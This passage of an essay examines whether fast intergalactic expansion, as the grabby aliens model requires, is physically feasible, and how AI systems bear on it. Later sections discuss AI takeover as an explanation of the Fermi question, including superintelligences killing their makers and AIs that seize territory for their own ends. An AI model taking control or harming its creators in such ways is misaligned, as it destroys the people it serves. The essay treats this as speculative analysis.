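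Armstrong and Sandberg leave out magnetic sails, which would brake by pushing against the magnetic field of the target galaxy. They call the idea exotic, and a sail would have to work at extreme speeds. But even a sail that only slowed a fusion probe from 0.8c to 0.5c before the rocket took over would cut the launch mass from 13.6 tonnes to 20 kilograms, not counting the sail.

The table's last row relies on the expansion of the universe, which gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. This reduces the fuel needed to brake at very distant galaxies, but a probe that has coasted almost to rest has averaged much less than 0.99c, so the method cannot support a fast frontier.

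Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*, proposes a way to reach the Andromeda galaxy without fuel. A spacecraft would swing past a small black hole orbiting the giant one at the centre of our galaxy, leave at 0.1c, and brake the same way on arrival. The strength of steel limits the speed, because the black hole's tides would tear a faster craft apart. Gould assumes a craft 10 metres across. By his formula, a craft 1 metre across could go about twice as fast, which is still well short of the speed the grabby aliens model requires.

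### Sending enough copies

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive and repair any impact weaker than a grenade blast, which they put at 800 kilojoules. At 0.99c, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram is enough to destroy it. To have one probe arrive, on average, a civilization must launch

R = e^(dAρ)

of them, where d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies within reach, about 13 billion light years away, this gives 31 probes at 0.99c, which they round up to 40. At 0.8c and 0.5c it gives fewer than two, so they send pairs.

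These numbers depend on a frontal area of one square centimetre. Armstrong and Sandberg say that a probe only has to pack itself that tightly while coasting, but a 35-tonne probe with that cross-section would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. With a frontal area of one square metre and everything else unchanged, a probe at 0.8c would have essentially no chance of reaching the farthest galaxies. It would still have about a one in four chance of surviving a trip of 3.26 million light years, or about two in three at 0.5c. This is a serious problem for the plan to reach every galaxy from a single launch site, but a civilization expanding from one galaxy to the next could compensate by sending a few more probes.

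Dust is the other weak point that Armstrong and Sandberg admit. They warn that if large grains were ten times as common, travel beyond our local group of galaxies would become difficult. But even at that density, their formula gives a probe with their original frontal area about a three-in-four chance of covering 100 million light years at 0.99c. Space inside galaxies is far dustier, and they accept that launching directly from the Sun may be impossible. They propose staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy, which would take on the order of 100,000 years to reach at 0.1c.

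The formula covers only collisions, but the machines also have to work when they arrive. Crossing 3.26 million light years at 0.8c takes 4.1 million years, or 2.4 million by the probe's own clock. The Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have travelled for less than fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that if a payload can stay inert for a trip between stars, it can probably do so for a longer one, but no experiment comes close to testing this.

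Extra copies are a good defence against random failures. If only one fusion probe in ten thousand still worked on arrival, launching enough of them would take about seven years of the swarm's output instead of six hours. But more copies would not help if every probe had the same flaw, such as a material that always decays after a million years. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves list a limit on how long machines can function as one possible reason such expansion could be impossible.

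### Energy and the launcher

Loeb is right about energy by present standards. A 15-tonne probe at 0.8c has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Launching it at 50% efficiency would use about three years of humanity's current energy consumption. The Sun emits that much energy in five millionths of a second.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose capturing the Sun's light with a swarm of collectors made from Mercury. Automated machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet and use the power to mine it and build more collectors. Because each batch of collectors would power the next, taking Mercury apart would take only about 31 years. The finished swarm would turn a third of the Sun's output into useful power, and only six hours of that power would launch 1.5 billion fusion probes at 760 million galaxies. The plan requires technology that does not exist, but no new physics.

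The launcher is a larger gap in the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with magnets, and cite theoretical efficiencies close to 100 percent, but they don't say how long the barrel would be. Reaching 0.8c at ten thousand times Earth's gravity would require a barrel about four times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams would avoid the barrel, but a laser accelerating a probe to that speed at one Earth gravity would have to stay on target for about 0.65 light years. In the Project Setu design, the craft accelerates over a few million kilometres, but it is millions of times lighter.

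Loeb has been more hopeful about propulsion elsewhere. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020), which he wrote with Manasvi Lingam, examines how natural sources could push sails to relativistic speeds, within limits set by gas and dust. His objection about energy is much weaker for a civilization that can use most of a star's light than for anything humans could build soon, where it is strong.

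### Ship speed and expansion speed

The frontier advances more slowly than the probes travel, because the probes stop to build copies. Suppose probes travel at 0.8c between stars 5 light years apart and stop at each star for 500 years, the replication time in Freitas's design. Each hop takes about 506 years, so the frontier advances at about 0.01c. If the same probes instead travel 3.26 million light years between stops of 10,000 years, the stops add only about 0.25% to the journey time, and the frontier advances at almost 0.8c. Each stop could last 2.4 million years before the expansion speed fell below half of lightspeed.

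Civilizations could reach the model's expansion speed only if they sent probes on to other galaxies before filling each one. Filling a galaxy the size of ours at 0.01c would take about ten million years, but the next probes could leave long before that.

*Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post responding to Armstrong and Sandberg, proposes that probes avoid stopping by gathering material and copying themselves in flight. A reader objected that a probe would have to accelerate everything it collected to its own speed, which would take a huge amount of energy. The author replied that probes could instead stop rarely enough to keep their average speed above 0.9c.

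Over very long distances, stops can extend a probe's range. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe, and stopping to relaunch lets it regain speed. In Sandberg's figures, a probe launched once at 0.5c can reach about 4 billion light years, while one that relaunches every billion years can reach 7.5 billion. Stopping early to collect energy can also shorten the total travel time. In one of his examples, a group that can manage only 0.55c first gathers resources from nearby stars, then reaches a target 200 light years away before a rival that set out directly at 0.83c. The gathering has to last between about 7 and 40 years, because less time yields too little energy and more gives the rival too long a head start.

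Sandberg also calculates when it makes sense to wait for better ships. Over a billion light years, traveling at 0.8c instead of 0.5c saves 750 million years, so a civilization that expected such an improvement could take ten million years to develop it and still arrive far sooner. This supports Hanson's point that the speeds humans can design for today are weak evidence of how fast a mature frontier would move.

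## What changes if AI systems do the expanding

Putting AI systems in charge of the expansion changes less than it might seem to, because the designs for fast probes already rely on them. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that future engineers will be able to copy anything in nature, including intelligence and self-replication, and that machines will be able to take over any task people can do. Their launch masses and energy requirements therefore already include what AI contributes.

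It is less clear how capable the AI would have to be. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg assumes that an AI with general, human-like abilities could run the whole project. But he suspects that something simpler might be enough, since many animals build elaborate structures without much general intelligence. When he ranks the open research questions, he gives one star to the AI requirements for space mining and three to the distribution of large dust grains.

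### What removing the crew saves

A ship carrying couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-replicating probe. Armstrong and Sandberg reject it because it would weigh thousands of tonnes, accelerate slowly and have a "whole host of social problems". But a civilization that can use most of a star's light could still launch ships that heavy. Launch energy is proportional to payload, so sending 5,000-tonne ships to every galaxy within reach at 0.8c would take about 114,000 years of the solar swarm's output, ten times as long as for their 500-tonne machine.

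The length of the trip is a much bigger problem. Even by the ship's own clock, crossing 3.26 million light years at 0.8c would take nearly 100,000 human generations. A machine can switch itself off for most of that time. It also needs no air or food, and no shielding for human bodies.

AI is hardest to replace at the destination. A question sent home from 3.26 million light years away would take 3.26 million years to arrive, so the probe has to find an asteroid, mine it, fix what has broken and build the next launcher without help. Sandberg adds that the probes would need to do their own astronomy and planning, since the original design assumed that they knew where they were going. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the AI and its blueprints to fit in a few grams of storage as dense as DNA. They don't separately estimate the mass of the computer that would run the AI, though the computer also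 has to fit into the 30-gram payload.

Having an AI on board does not reduce the energy of a collision. A dust grain that hits hard enough to destroy the probe also destroys its repair system. An AI probe must also slow down as much on arrival as a crewed ship would, using an engine that works at a very small size. Radiation damages electronics as well as people, and a machine that has switched itself off cannot repair the damage until it switches back on.

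Better engineering, whether by humans or AI, could ease some of these problems. Sandberg mentions an unpublished, informal analysis suggesting that materials built atom by atom could shield a probe well enough for travel between stars. He also cites a calculation by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin in which a magnetic sail slows a probe from 0.99c to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. AI systems might help find and build such technology sooner, but they would face the same physical limits.

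Automation also makes slow expansion easier. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at only 0.01c. It would need about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth receives in nine hours, and it could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. Machines that can wait out a long trip have less need to travel fast. AI therefore makes expansion more likely at every speed, including speeds at which we should see many civilizations, so the grabby aliens model needs another reason for them to expand fast.

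### Why faster AI progress on Earth barely matters

Hanson and colleagues already allow humanity roughly ten million years to turn grabby, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the age of the universe. If AI let us launch the first probes a thousand years sooner, a frontier moving at 0.8c would be 800 light years further out at any later date. In the model, our descendants first meet aliens at least 200 million years from now, so a head start of a thousand years makes no visible difference.

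In June 2026, SpaceX unveiled a satellite for AI computing in orbit, but, as Ivliev points out, nothing humans have built can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth. Ivliev roughly guesses that reaching that stage will take 50 to 200 years, and the model allows enough time even if that guess is off by a factor of a thousand.

AI could matter more by changing the share of civilizations that go on to expand. The model uses the date humanity appeared to estimate how often grabby civilizations appear, so if a larger share of civilizations turn grabby, there must be fewer civilizations to begin with. Hanson and colleagues calculate that the chance of turning grabby must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect even one other quiet civilization in the history of our galaxy, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years on average. If AI makes expansion close to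 automatic, we are probably the Milky Way's first civilization.

### Whether competition sets the speed

Competition might be the missing reason to expand quickly. Hanson argued in an earlier paper, which Armstrong and Sandberg discuss, that a species spreading from star to star will evolve to expand rapidly without concern for saving resources. The colonies that move on fastest start most of the new ones, so their habits come to dominate the frontier.

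The effect could be strong if probes hop between galaxies. With hops of 3.26 million light years, the frontier passes through about 300 generations of colonies in a billion light years. If its rivals travelled at 0.8c, a lineage just 1 percent faster would finish about 10 million light years ahead and reach the last three galaxies first.

The same reasoning applies to values. An AI that wants territory for its own sake will set off at once, while one that worries about doing harm will deliberate first, so the first should end up with more of the universe. AI might speed up this selection, because machines can copy and alter themselves quickly, but it might also end it. If the first AI to take control fixes its goals permanently and copies them without error, all its colonies will have the same goals, so selection can't favor some over others. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan allows little evolution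 in any case, because launching directly at every galaxy puts at most two steps between the original culture and any of its colonies.

Their own argument for haste relies on foresight, so it would apply even to an AI whose goals never change. A civilization that would be happy to leave the universe empty might still occupy it first, to stop rivals from doing so or to keep its own dissidents from escaping. Agents with gentle aims have the same reason to take territory early and pursue those aims later, which reduces the advantage of being greedy. Speed also helps without rivals, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 0.5c can reach 116 million galaxies, while those launched at 0.99c can reach 4.1 billion.

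However, a kilogram at 0.99c has about 1,200 times the kinetic energy of a kilogram at 0.1c. Sandberg says that for nearby targets "a leisurely pace might be totally acceptable" if nobody is competing. An AI that only wanted a few backups of itself would have little reason to use the extra energy to travel faster.

*Against Grabby Expansion* (Sebastian, 2026), a minor independent manuscript, argues that selection instead works against expanders, because the burdens of expansion grow faster than its reach and expanders exhaust themselves. In the accompanying simulation, they die off. But Sebastian acknowledges that the simulation takes its assumptions about those burdens from the argument it illustrates, so it adds no independent evidence.

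None of these pressures can raise the physical limit on speed. If dust or engine weight holds every ship below 0.1c, even the most ruthless AI will expand more slowly than that. A low engineering limit is therefore a serious threat to the model, because competition can't make up for it. If the limit is near lightspeed, and a mature civilization can approach it without devoting everything to the effort, then greedy and cautious civilizations will travel at almost the same speed. That would support the model's assumption of a single speed for everyone.

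### Whether AI takeover explains the silence

The Fermi question is why we see no aliens when there have been so many places and so much time for them to arise. One proposed answer is that civilizations build AI systems that destroy them, but those systems would still exist afterwards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) calls the Fermi question "orthogonal to AI issues", since biological creatures and superintelligences could both build fast probes.

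*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* makes the same point about unfriendly AI. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all matter from becoming life that lasts and expands. The essay argues that hostile AI cannot be the main part of it, because we neither see such an AI nor have been wiped out by one. Not having been wiped out is weak evidence if we take our survival as given. The strength of the evidence from not seeing one depends on how fast such AIs expand. In a universe half full of visible AI civilizations expanding at 0.99c, the chance of seeing none is about 98 percent.

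AI takeover is therefore compatible with an empty sky if the AI systems expand at nearly the speed of light, but then their speed explains the empty sky and the takeover adds nothing to the explanation. The AI systems would also have to be rare. *IABIED and The Fermi Paradox*, a reader's comment on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if superintelligence is inevitable and always spreads, life like ours must be very rare. That seems right at any expansion speed, because if expanding civilizations were common, we would either see them or never have arisen.

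Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues instead that AI ends civilizations before they can settle a second planet. In his account, AI advances much faster than space travel, so technical civilizations last only 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. With optimistic values for the other terms, the result is one or two at any time, which fits the failure of radio searches to find any. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) also links accelerating technology to a shrinking window for detection.

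Garrett's proposal explains radio silence better than it explains the absence of expansion. He accepts that a machine civilization would be especially suited to space travel, and he doubts that a superintelligence would need its makers to survive. Yet he supposes that both usually perish, and his one clear mechanism is a nuclear war that military AI sets off before any machine can look after itself. If a superintelligence instead kills its makers with an engineered virus, his other example, it survives and can leave. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that such a machine culture's activities should be visible too.

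The filter would have to be extremely reliable. Garrett's optimistic values imply that a new civilization arises in the Milky Way about once a century, which makes 50 million over 5 billion years. If AI had destroyed all but one in a million of them, along with itself, 50 would have been left to expand, and most of those would have had time to cross the Galaxy even at 0.01c. The filter would have to be more reliable still to account for other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at 0.5c could have reached us by now.

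They also point out that extinction would have to happen every time before the first probes leave. Some civilizations might settle their own planetary system before they develop the most dangerous technologies, and probes could launch within a few decades of those technologies being developed. Garrett could avoid the problem by assuming that civilizations are much rarer, as many biologists do, but that would leave little for AI to explain.

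A surviving AI might also choose to stay at home. According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI systems would give up expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that a civilization should send out backups whenever pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is what it gives up to make the backups. This is a fair reason to doubt that every AI would stay at home, but a much weaker reason to expect a fast frontier, because each backup after the first few distant ones adds very little safety.

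### Human survival and the speed limit

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation, leads to a more pessimistic answer. Olson and Ord write q for the fraction of civilizations at humanity's stage that go on to expand across the cosmos. If few expand, many can arise without filling the space that later ones need. Under the SIA, any prior P(q) therefore becomes proportional to P(q)/q. Someone who initially thought q was equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/200 should become 99 percent confident that it is 1/200.

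Olson and Ord show that the danger of extinction remains even though a low q could mean that civilizations simply choose to stay at home. If expansion requires a civilization to pass several independent tests, such as surviving and then choosing to expand, the SIA lowers the estimated chance of passing each one by the same rule. Searching the sky and finding nothing leaves the estimate of q unchanged. Only launching our own expansion would restore the original estimate.

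The SIA shifts probability towards endings that leave nothing behind to expand, like the ones Garrett describes, and not towards a takeover by an expanding AI. Such an AI would fill space just as its makers might have done, so in the model it counts towards q. This result depends on which observers we count. In comments on his study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook reported that the SIA no longer implies doom once he includes simulated civilizations like ours.

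Olson and Ord tie this pessimism to their prediction that practical spacecraft speeds will turn out to be low, since both follow from the same reasoning. If much faster craft begin to look feasible, they say, the case for increased risk to humanity also fails. Rapid AI progress could matter here after all, by producing that engineering evidence sooner. But if existing surveys would have detected nearly all expanding civilizations, the fact that we have seen none already removes the reason to predict low speeds. A fast probe would then not contradict the SIA, and the lower estimate of our chances would remain.
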